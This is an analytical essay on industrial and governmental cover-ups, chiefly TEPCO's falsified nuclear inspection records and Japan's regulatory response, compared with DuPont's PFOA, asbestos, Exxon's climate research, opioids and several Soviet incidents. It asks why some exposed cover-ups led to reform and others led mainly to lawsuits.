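In Japan, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also regulated it, and two exposed cover-ups at the electricity company TEPCO didn't end that arrangement. After the first exposure, in 2002, the company's leaders lost their jobs and Japan passed new laws. The second, in 2007, revealed that TEPCO had hidden a reactor accident since 1978. Parliament took safety regulation away from the ministry only in 2012, after three reactors at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down.

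### The inspector's letter

On 3 July 2000 an inspector from a General Electric (GE) subsidiary that checked TEPCO's reactors wrote to the Japanese trade ministry, giving his real name and address. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, describes his allegations in *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*. He said that TEPCO had falsified records of cracks in a steam dryer, a reactor component that removes moisture from steam, and that somebody had edited video tapes to hide the repair.

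The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day to ask whether this was true, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. The company replied in writing a day later. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported that late that year officials also gave TEPCO the inspector's name, against government policy.

CNIC says the case then lay "virtually untouched for two years". TEPCO's chronology shows more activity than that, but much of it was correspondence between the regulator and the company it suspected. In one of the two cases under review, officials asked about the wrong reactor, and GE confirmed the mistake only in May 2002. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cites some sources as saying that officials couldn't confirm the tip at first because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment.

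A harsher explanation is that the ministry helped hide the problem. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a 2002 newspaper report that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to conceal the information. The trade publication NS Energy noted that the ministry never formally ordered new inspections, which would have made the matter public.

The inquiry widened in May 2002, when GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more suspect cases. On 29 August the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had taken over safety regulation in 2001, published 29 cases. It said none seriously threatened safety, but CNIC says this assessment relied on TEPCO's own calculations.

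TEPCO later accepted that it had acted improperly in 16 cases. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes one involving cracks in a core shroud, the steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel. An English inspection report mentioned signs of cracks but the Japanese version did not, which is hard to explain as careless record-keeping.

### Resignations and a record penalty

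On 2 September TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president and the vice president in charge of nuclear power would resign. The industry minister, Takeo Hiranuma, had warned that the company's conduct could make people distrust the country's energy policy. He also conceded that the scandal would set back a plan to burn fuel containing plutonium at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). The government thus had reason to restore trust in TEPCO for the sake of both public safety and its own nuclear programme.

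A more serious deception soon came out. In 1991 and 1992, people testing reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had apparently injected air into its containment vessel, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. This lowered the measured leakage rate. NISA planned to close the reactor for a year, the longest suspension ever for a Japanese commercial reactor and the most severe penalty short of cancelling its licence, according to *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*. NS Energy reported that TEPCO dismissed one employee, punished eight others and said it had found no dishonesty in any other leak test.

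By spring 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were shut down. Shorrock (2011) describes the shutdown as temporary. TEPCO supplied the Tokyo region, where demand for electricity peaks in summer, so the government had a strong reason to let the reactors restart.

### What the new laws changed

Parliament amended the nuclear laws in autumn 2002. IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* reports that every operator now had to include quality assurance in its safety programme, and that inspectors would check compliance. Parliament also created the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which began inspecting plants and analysing safety for NISA in 2003. Companies also had to carry out and record inspections that had previously been voluntary, and they faced higher penalties for violations.

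These measures reach the fourth of the five grades, so the exposure did bring some reform. But they didn't make the regulator more independent.

NISA remained part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the trade ministry's successor, which was also responsible for the energy supply. The new technical organisation gave NISA more help, but it didn't supervise NISA, and the government had assembled it from parts of three existing bodies. The governor of Aomori, another prefecture with nuclear facilities, asked the government to take NISA out of METI. According to CNIC's *Govt Agency Proposes "Defects Standards" and Citizens Against the Plan*, the government proposed, as a compromise, giving NISA the same rank within METI as the energy agency it had belonged to.

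The government set up a committee to review how officials had handled the inspector's letter. Its chairman was a former head of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an official advisory body. The committee's report in October recommended clearer procedures and better training, but CNIC complained that it held nobody responsible, not even for the telephone call to TEPCO.

### Permission to run with cracks

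The most disputed reform let reactors keep running with some cracks. Under the old rules, operators generally had to repair or replace any cracked part, however small the crack. From October 2003, they could instead calculate how fast the crack would grow and leave the part in service if the part would remain strong enough. CNIC warned that a core shroud could stay in use with cracks as long as half its circumference. Fukushima's prefectural assembly voted to oppose the change.

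Hideo Kobayashi, an engineering professor, defends it in *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant*, an entry in a database of engineering failures. Specialists began drafting the standard around 1993 and published it in 2000. Government panels endorsed it in July 2002, a month before the scandal. American engineers had used a similar standard since the 1970s. Kobayashi thinks some Japanese engineers ignored the old rule because it made no sense to treat every crack as if the part were new.

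This may explain why people hid harmless cracks, although it doesn't excuse false reports. A realistic rule could also encourage honesty, because engineers who reported a small crack would no longer fear a needless shutdown. But the rule relied on calculations from companies that had just admitted to falsifying records. Operators had to report their assessments of cracks to the government, except for flaws too small to need assessing. CNIC objected that the law required companies to keep their ordinary inspection records but didn't require them to submit these to the regulator.

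Other exposures had also sped up existing plans, such as the plan for a European data protection law, but in TEPCO's case one of the plans was to give the industry more freedom.

### A chain reaction hidden since 1978

More irregularities came to light in 2006, and NISA ordered the electricity companies to search their past records. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002. The three-year time limit for punishment had passed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. In March the company also disclosed six unrecorded safety problems, including the breakdown of a backup diesel generator during a trial in 1995 (World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification*).

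Two of the hidden events were accidental chain reactions. Control rods keep a reactor shut down by absorbing neutrons, and a chain reaction can start if they slip out of position. On 15 March Hokuriku Electric Power admitted that its Shika reactor had started a chain reaction during an inspection in 1999, and NISA ordered the company to stop the reactor, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear reactor’s criticality accident covered up* (2007). A week later TEPCO disclosed a similar accident at reactor 3 of Fukushima Daiichi on 2 November 1978. Five rods had slipped, and the reaction probably lasted up to seven and a half hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents* (2007).

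TEPCO's secrecy about the 1978 accident may have allowed the same fault to recur. The Japan Times' *Try learning from a critical mistake* (2007) lists cases of control rods slipping at four plants between 1988 and 2002. If TEPCO had reported the accident, other operators would have had a reason to check their equipment and procedures much earlier.

By the end of March the companies had reported 97 irregularities at nuclear plants, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007). The companies disclosed most of them late and under official orders, rather than through leaks, so the government could present them as a clean-up of the past. The Atomic Energy Commission, which advised the government on nuclear policy, had called the cover-ups serious. But NISA concluded in April that the inspection system was working effectively,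 because nobody had reported illegal falsification since the system began in October 2003. The Commission accepted NISA's planned countermeasures as appropriate in *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007).

NISA's reasoning was weak. Hokuriku had hidden an accident for nearly eight years and TEPCO had hidden one for over 28, so three and a half years without a report proved very little. An IAEA mission nevertheless commended Japan that year for updating its nuclear laws.

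### Why the regulator stayed in the ministry

None of the exposed falsification had obviously harmed anyone. By contrast, an accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura in 1999 killed two workers and exposed hundreds of other people to radiation. Within three months parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies, and the government later increased the Nuclear Safety Commission's staff from 20 to 92. Visible harm thus produced a quick response even though there had been no long cover-up. But this response still left the trade ministry in charge of regulating power reactors.

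Officials could also treat the 2002 scandal as a set of smaller problems. TEPCO could replace its leaders and punish the employees who had rigged the leak tests. Parliament could require better records and a clearer standard for cracks. Each remedy was reasonable, but none addressed the complaint that METI, which needed the reactors to run, also decided whether they were safe.

The strongest outside criticism came from Fukushima Prefecture. Its Energy Policy Review Committee's *Interim Report* (2002) called the national government's responsibility "extremely grave" and accused the government of holding local residents in contempt. A prefecture could make restarting a reactor politically difficult, but it couldn't reorganise a national ministry.

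### What the falsified inspections did not cause

The meltdowns of March 2011 resulted from an earthquake and tsunami, not from the falsified inspections. The earthquake and tsunami cut off all alternating-current power to the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi. Their cooling systems stopped and the fuel melted (Ministry of the Environment, 2013).

The falsification and the poor preparation for a tsunami are arguably connected, because weak oversight allowed both. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* named the earthquake and tsunami as the major direct causes of the disaster, but also found that problems with accident prevention had helped make it so serious.

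Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, traces the decisions about tsunami defences. In July 2002, a month before the scandal, a government earthquake body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could occur off Fukushima. In 2006 NISA told operators to check their plants against new guidelines, which covered tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers then commissioned a calculation based on the 2002 warning. In spring 2008 the calculation showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea.

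The engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, instead asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and left the existing tsunami height estimate in place. The head of the engineers' group saw this as "buying time". In 2009 colleagues rejected the engineers' proposal for a joint team on tsunami defences, partly because nobody could design equipment without an agreed water level.

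These events partly support the argument about oversight, because more than four years after NISA's request, TEPCO still had not built the defences the engineers wanted. But an independent regulator might have missed the problem too, because much of the debate took place inside TEPCO. Prosecutors learned the details in 2012 and 2013, and the public heard them only from 2017. Muto's superiors and colleagues may also have sincerely doubted the estimate, and TEPCO still maintains that its precautions were reasonable.

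Okuyama also gives an example of TEPCO's influence outside METI. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked education ministry officials to soften a draft report on past tsunamis. By 8 March, three days before the tsunami struck, the officials had added that there was too little data to tell whether the earthquakes that caused such tsunamis had occurred repeatedly.

### The response after March 2011

In December 2011, parliament appointed its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission. It was the first in Japan's constitutional history to be independent of the bureaucracy. In July 2012, the commission reported that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. It blamed the practice of letting the bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power also regulate it, and an industry habit of covering up small accidents.

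In his introduction the chairman also blamed Japanese culture, particularly obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. This cultural explanation is less convincing, because TEPCO's engineers proposed defences that their superiors postponed. It also makes those superiors seem less responsible.

The commission's report can't have caused the main reform, because parliament had voted about two weeks earlier, on 20 June 2012, to replace NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) outside METI. The NRA began work that September. Critics had demanded this separation after the 2002 scandal, so the exposure had helped to identify the problem, but it took a disaster to overcome resistance to the change.

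TEPCO's later deceit also came out too late to influence that vote. The company admitted the meltdowns only in May 2011. It apologised in 2016, when the NRA was almost four years old, after an outside panel found that TEPCO's president had told staff during the crisis not to use the word "meltdown" in public.

### Chubu Electric's earthquake data

A new scandal has since tested the independent regulator, the NRA. Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where scientists expect a huge earthquake. It told the regulator it had produced 20 simulations of the shaking for each assessment and used the one closest to the average. In fact, employees often produced many sets of simulations and chose a convenient one. In other cases they picked the result first and adjusted the other 19 to make it look average. An outside committee found false explanations, concealment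 or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant* reports that the company began manipulating the data no later than 2012 and had ignored internal warnings since 2018. The NRA hadn't detected the manipulation. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved the earthquake estimate in September 2023.

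The NRA learned of the fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025. *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that NRA staff interviewed the whistleblower and met several times with Chubu, which admitted misconduct that December. The public heard about it in January 2026, 11 months after the tip, compared with almost 26 months in the TEPCO case. The NRA's chairman said the agency would scrap the current safety review. In an earlier case, the NRA continued to review a reactor at Shimane although the operator had falsified documents (IOL's *Japan's nuclear safety not enough*). It may have been stricter with Chubu because the company's false data underpinned the safety review itself.

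In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications to restart the reactors, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The outside committee had found that workers felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The government again had a reason to limit the damage to one company. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* that the government was speeding up reactor restarts because of rising energy costs and pressure to cut carbon emissions.

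On 26 November Chubu gave the industry minister a plan to reform its organisation and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that Chubu asked the man who was president at the time of the misconduct to voluntarily return half of six months' pay. The company didn't punish the president who had just resigned, because it hadn't confirmed that he was directly involved.

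## When exposed concealment leads to lawsuits and little regulation

Japan changed its nuclear laws within months of learning about TEPCO's falsified inspections. When a company has hidden the dangers of a product that harms people gradually, the response is often slower and comes mainly from courts. DuPont concealed the dangers of a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, asbestos companies hid what they knew about the dangers of asbestos dust, and Exxon publicly questioned global warming after its own scientists had predicted it. All three revelations led to lawsuits, but national rules took decades or still don't exist.

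### What an internal memo proves in court

People who sue a manufacturer for failing to warn them usually have to show that it knew, or should have known, of the danger. A memo from the company's own files may settle this question, which expert witnesses can otherwise argue about for weeks. If the company was telling customers the opposite at the time, the memo also supports a claim of fraud and gives a jury a reason to add punitive damages. It can even allow a claim that would otherwise be too late, because many American courts extend the time limit when a defendant has hidden the facts.

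An invented example shows why evidence of concealment often leads to a settlement. Suppose a sick worker has a 50% chance of winning $2 million, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. On average, the worker would gain $800,000 from a trial and the company would lose $1.2 million, so both are better off settling for any amount in between. Then a memo turns up that raises the worker's chance to 80% and the likely award to $5 million. The settlement range rises to between $3.8 million and $4.2 million but is still $400,000 wide.

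The settlement range widens if other people could also use the memo. If its appearance in open court would cost the company another $3 million in later lawsuits, the company should be willing to pay up to $7.2 million to settle, with part of that money buying secrecy. The worker may be seriously ill and has little reason to refuse, although regulators and other customers would have learned something from a trial.

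### DuPont and PFOA

PFAS are more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that resist water and oil and hardly break down in nature. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) found that the industry knew by 1970 that PFAS were highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed, about 40 years before public health researchers did.

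They based this on only 39 documents, compared with over 14 million in the tobacco archive. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont, obtained these documents in court, so they may include an unusually high share of damaging ones. The industry also made some findings public. In 1980 the medical director of 3M, the other main manufacturer, published a study that found the chemicals in workers' blood but reported no ill effects.

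The exposure began with a lawsuit that the Tennants, a farming family, filed in 1998 and settled in 2001. The case established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which seeped into the ground and local water. Internal papers showed that DuPont and 3M had evidence of harm to health and the environment as early as 1976.

Residents near the plant then brought a class action. DuPont set aside $108 million for it and agreed to medical monitoring that could cost up to $235 million more, according to a newspaper report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA*. The settlement also paid for a panel of scientists, whose reports publicly established in 2011 that PFOA harms people, with effects including kidney and testicular cancer. More than 3,500 people later received $670.7 million for their injuries, or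 about $190,000 each.

The federal penalty was much smaller. American law requires chemical companies to report substantial risks, and in 2004 the EPA used evidence from the Tennant case to accuse DuPont of failing to do so. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) reports the agency's claim that DuPont had held relevant information since 1981. The company said it had understood the reporting rules differently, and it admitted no liability. It paid a $10.25 million fine and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but Gaber and colleagues calculate that it was less than 2% of DuPont's yearly revenue from PFOA.

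Regulators were slow to limit PFOA in drinking water. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* lists the levels at which DuPont had to provide clean water or treatment to people living near the plant. The level was 150 parts per billion in 2002, 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. The rest of the country had no binding federal limit until 2024, when the EPA set a limit of 0.004 parts per billion each for PFOA and PFOS, a related chemical.

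The 2024 limit on PFOA in drinking water is 37,500 times stricter than the 2002 level. DuPont's documents could prove that the company had known of a danger, as the people suing it needed to show, but regulators couldn't use them to determine how much PFOA was safe to drink.

Water suppliers have until 2029 to meet the 2024 limits. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the EPA proposed in May 2026 to delay this deadline until 2031 and to withdraw its limits on three other PFAS and on mixtures of certain PFAS. A federal appeals court had refused in January to cancel these limits without a full hearing, and it heard arguments on the whole rule in September.

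One of the three chemicals is GenX, which replaced PFOA at the West Virginia plant, so PFOA may keep its limit while its substitute loses one. The EPA's stated reason, given by its head, Lee Zeldin, is that the previous administration skipped steps the law requires, as LaMotte (2026) reports in *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration*.

### Asbestos and the ban of 1989

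Asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after somebody breathes them in. In the late 1970s, lawyers for sick workers obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives of two manufacturers, Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville, discussed keeping coverage of asbestos disease out of a trade magazine.

Asbestos lawsuits and federal limits on asbestos dust in workplaces both predate the exposure of these letters. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, dates the modern era of asbestos litigation to 1973, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in favour of an insulation worker. The letters added proof of deliberate concealment, which made punitive damages easier to win. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, and payments across the industry eventually reached tens of billions of dollars.

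The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991. At the time, the chemical safety law required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of making a product safe enough, and the judges ruled that it hadn't properly considered milder measures. The executives' letters didn't help the EPA meet this requirement, because they were evidence of lying in the 1930s, not of whether a warning label would make a brake lining safe.

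Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies were still importing. The ban doesn't cover asbestos already installed in buildings.

Industry associations challenged the parts that affected chlorine and chemical manufacturers, while a union and several health groups argued that the ban was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the industry groups' opening brief gave this question little more than a sentence. The ban therefore stayed in place, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had the power to impose it.

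Two months earlier, another panel of the court had cancelled the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. The agency had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the panel held that the EPA must judge each use separately. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* reports that an earlier EPA assessment of the solvent had covered 53 uses. It suggests that the ruling could disrupt regulation as much as the 1991 asbestos decision did.

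### Exxon's research and the suits over deception

After Inside Climate News revealed Exxon's early climate research in 2015, the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts investigated whether the company had misled the public and its shareholders. New York eventually sued on the narrower claim that Exxon had lied to shareholders about the carbon cost it used in its internal accounts, and a judge rejected the claim, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Exxon's research from the 1970s was of little use in proving a claim about recent accounting.

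Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019, alleging that it had deceived consumers as well as investors. Exxon called the complaint baseless and politically motivated. The two sides were still fighting over evidence in April 2026, when the state filed previously undisclosed documents, including testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on Exxon's plans to make fuel from algae. Regunberg (2026), an advocate, reports in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* that Weissman called a company press release about this work "patently false" and said he had told the company so.

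More than 70 state and local governments have accused oil companies of deceiving the public, as Mother Jones reports in *GOP Lawmakers Are Pushing “Alarming” Bills to Shield Big Oil* (2026). Accusing the companies of lying has a legal advantage because states have always been able to punish deceit, whereas the companies argue that only the federal government can regulate pollution that crosses state borders. An Oregon judge let Multnomah County's $51 billion lawsuit proceed because the county sought damages for deception, not for the pollution itself, according to the Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*.

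The advantage has a drawback, because the more a case depends on the lie, the less a victory would restrict the product. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and another oil company, Suncor, in 2018, and the case reached the United States Supreme Court on 5 October 2026. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the suit was "not an effort to reduce emissions". He said the companies could sell as much oil as they liked once consumers were properly informed.

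Other courts have rejected the distinction. The Supreme Court of Maryland dismissed three climate lawsuits in 2026, and one of its justices wrote that local governments were trying to use state law to regulate conduct around the world. The United States Supreme Court should rule in the Boulder case by summer 2027. With one justice absent, the court could split evenly and let the case continue, or it could decide that the companies appealed too early, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

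Exxon has not yet had to pay damages in any of these suits. New York and Vermont have passed laws that charge large polluters for past emissions, but two federal district courts have struck down New York's law (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*).

### Rules written into opioid settlements

During the Boulder hearing, Justice Elena Kagan compared the climate cases to the earlier lawsuits over tobacco and opioids and called them "chapter three". Opioids are a mixed case because the settlements changed how some companies do business. Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. In 2021 three drug distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion to state and local governments. The distributors also agreed to share shipment data through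 an independent clearinghouse to make suspicious orders easier to spot. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids.

A settlement binds only those who sign it, and often only for a fixed period, whereas a regulator imposing similar requirements would normally have applied them to every company.

### Why regulators did less than courts

The harm in these cases was slow and scattered. Congress passed an oil pollution law the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which was widely shown on television. Television could not show PFOA causing cancer in West Virginia, and the link became public only through the scientific panel that DuPont's settlement had funded. Even then, the finding covered only one of thousands of chemicals. A company can switch to a related chemical faster than a regulator can collect evidence about it, as the replacement of PFOA with GenX suggests.

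Regulators also lacked information that the companies had. DuPont's papers became public partly because one lawyer donated them to an archive. Gaber and colleagues recommend that settlements with chemical manufacturers require the release of documents, as the tobacco settlements did. In 2026, Exxon was still asking a court to protect it from some of Massachusetts's demands for evidence.

Economic dependence creates opponents of regulation besides the companies that hid the danger. Associations of water suppliers sued the EPA over its PFAS limits because they would have to pay for the filters. They reasonably argue that polluters should bear the cost, but their lawsuit could overturn limits that protect their own customers. Oil is much harder to regulate because nearly every business and household uses it.

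Party loyalty matters most for climate change. President Trump's administration supported the oil companies in the Boulder case, and in December 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sided with them in a similar suit in Washington, D.C. Republicans in Congress have proposed a law that would end pending climate lawsuits and cancel the state laws on past emissions. A House committee scheduled the bill for consideration in September, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*, a press release from the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group. Opinion on PFAS is less divided. The administration says it will keep the limits on PFOA and PFOS but allow more time to comply.

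Settlements may also end public attention, because reporters have no trial or verdict to cover, but this is hard to demonstrate. The Tennants' settlement could have kept DuPont's papers secret, yet the EPA was using the evidence within three years.

### Whether lawsuits replace regulation or prepare it

Critics of these lawsuits see them as a form of regulation. Exxon's lawyer warned that 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy by asking juries for huge damages. When a federal appeals court dismissed a climate suit by New York City, it said the city was really trying to make companies pay for emissions anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*. If courts do a regulator's job, they do it case by case, usually after people have been hurt, and legislators may feel less pressure to act.

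Asbestos is the best evidence for this view. American consumption peaked in 1973 and had almost disappeared by 2024, mostly without a ban. Lawsuits, workplace rules and the availability of safer materials all contributed. PFAS manufacturers also stopped making PFOS in 2002 and eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products by the end of 2015, years before any national drinking-water limit. But asbestos doesn't show that the lawsuits prevented regulation. The EPA issued its first ban while the lawsuits were under way, and the ban failed because of how a court interpreted the chemical safety law. By 2024 few companies still used asbestos, so the lawsuits may even have made the second ban easier to pass.

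The opposing view is that lawsuits help lead to regulation by uncovering documents and making the old practice expensive. The PFAS cases support this view more strongly. The Tennant case gave the EPA its evidence against DuPont, and the class action paid for research on illnesses that nobody had publicly linked to PFOA. The EPA says it also used information from its own settlement with DuPont to set later limits around the plant. Without the lawsuits, the agency would have known much less about the chemicals it was supposed to regulate. The tobacco documents also came from lawsuits, and they influenced the guidelines for an international treaty.

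Still, the first national limits came 23 years after the Tennants' settlement, so if lawsuits prepared the way for regulation, they did so slowly. Lawsuits can also weaken regulation. The threat of having to pay climate damages has led the oil industry to ask Congress for immunity, and the proposed law would remove existing state rules as well as the lawsuits.

These cases give little reason to think that lawsuits caused the lack of regulation. Obstacles such as late and scattered harm slowed regulators and also left victims with few options besides suing. Lawsuits did the most to prepare for regulation when they made documents public or paid for missing research. A private payment to one family does neither unless someone preserves the evidence.

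Regulation can also lead to more lawsuits. In 2024 the EPA listed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which governs the clean-up of polluted sites, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in August 2026. Governments, water suppliers and property owners can now use that law to sue for their clean-up costs, according to Chemical Processing's *Court Upholds EPA’s PFOA, PFOS Superfund Designation*. Separately, a federal judge has scheduled five trials against DuPont for 2027 over cancers that people attribute to firefighting foam in their drinking water, according to Field (2026) in *DuPont Cancer Bellwether Trials Scheduled In PFAS MDL*. The trials may bring out more of the company's records, unless the parties settle first.

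## What separates cover-ups that led to reform from those that did not

Binding international rules followed Chernobyl and SARS, while DuPont and Exxon mostly faced lawsuits. The table compares ten cover-ups with one disaster that nobody hid, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The last column gives the highest grade of response that followed, whether or not the exposure caused it. The five grades are attention (1), dismissals (2), lawsuits and penalties (3), new domestic rules (4) and international obligations (5).

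| Case | Who hid what | Time to exposure | Harm still continuing? | Reform already drafted? | Who controlled the response | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | Soviet government: explosion and fallout | 15–19 years; official admission after 32 | Contamination remained | No | The government that hid it | 1 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet government: anthrax leak | 9 months to first reports; about 15 years to strong proof | Outbreak over, weapons programme continuing | No | Soviet, then Russian government | 1, then a non-binding statement |
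| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet officials: the accident and its scale | 2 days | Yes | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Soviet leaders; IAEA members | 5 |
| SARS, 2003 | Chinese officials: number of cases | About 5 months | Yes | Yes, revised health rules | Chinese leaders; WHO members | 5 |
| Tobacco | Companies: research and lobbying plans | Decades | Yes | Yes, plan for a treaty | American courts; WHO members | 5 |
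| Volkswagen | Company: cheating software | About 9 years | Yes | Yes, on-road test | American authorities; EU and its members | 4 |
| TEPCO, 2002 | Company: cracks and leak tests | About 10 years for the leak tests | None visible | Yes, but a looser rule on cracks | Ministry that promoted nuclear power | 4 |
| DuPont | Company: evidence that PFOA was toxic | About 25 years | Yes | No | Courts, then the EPA | 3; 4 only in 2024 |
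| Asbestos | Manufacturers: knowledge of disease | About 40 years | Yes | Partly, dust limits | Courts, then the EPA | 3; lasting ban (4) only in 2024 |
| Exxon | Company: what its climate research predicted | Over 35 years | Yes | Yes, failed climate bills | Courts and states | 3 |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Nobody hid the spill | None | Yes | Yes, a bill in Congress | Congress | 4 |

Neither how long a cover-up lasted nor whether the harm was continuing separates the strong responses from the weak ones. The tobacco companies and the Soviet government both kept their secrets for decades, but only the tobacco documents influenced a treaty. DuPont's chemical was still in people's drinking water when the company's papers became public, and a national limit on it took another 23 years.

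### Exxon Valdez: reform without a cover-up

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued about a general law on oil spills for 14 years. According to *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, agreement had looked unlikely, partly because of a dispute over whether a federal law should override state programmes. Yet in August 1990 both houses passed the Oil Pollution Act unanimously.

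The bill was introduced on 16 March 1989, eight days before the spill, according to NOAA, the American ocean agency. The spill didn't get it through Congress straight away. Each house had passed its own version by November 1989, but they needed nine more months to agree on a single text, according to Alyeska Pipeline's *1990*. In June 1990, *Oil Slicks* (Ridgeway, 1990) reported that the shipping and oil industries had stalled the bill, partly to avoid a requirement for sturdier tankers. During the negotiations, another tanker was burning and leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico. NOAA counts a further 8 million gallons spilled along American coasts between the summers of 1989 and 1990.

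*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, calls the final law the largest restructuring of pollution response in American history. Thousands of tankers switched to double hulls over the next 25 years, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*. Exxon also agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims and $125 million over criminal charges.

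Concealment is therefore not necessary for reform. The fuel factory accident at Tokaimura in Japan, which led to a new law within three months, is further evidence of this. Both cases also make it harder to attribute the reforms after Chernobyl or SARS to the cover-ups, since a visible disaster may be enough when a bill or set of guidelines is already written.

### Two exposures that changed little

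The Mayak explosion, also called the Kyshtym disaster after a nearby town, was large enough to matter. The Environment & Society Portal reports that it scattered 20 million curies of radioactive material over 20,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people. Bellona (2017), an environmental group, wrote that by many accounts the site was still contaminating its surroundings and making people ill.

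However, the secret came out slowly, so legislators and the public did not all learn of it at once. By the time the Soviet government admitted the explosion, few of the officials responsible for it were probably left to dismiss, and people angry about radiation and secrecy already had a more recent example in Chernobyl.

The Sverdlovsk case differs because the first exposure came early but lacked proof. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In January 1980 an émigré magazine reported an accident at a military site, and major British and West German newspapers took up the story. American intelligence agencies then re-examined satellite images from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, according to the National Security Archive.

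The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* shows that American officials still disagreed about whether the site had an active biological weapons programme. Most of the intelligence committee thought this was highly probable. The State Department thought that weapons stocks were involved in the accident but that the evidence of current production was inadequate.

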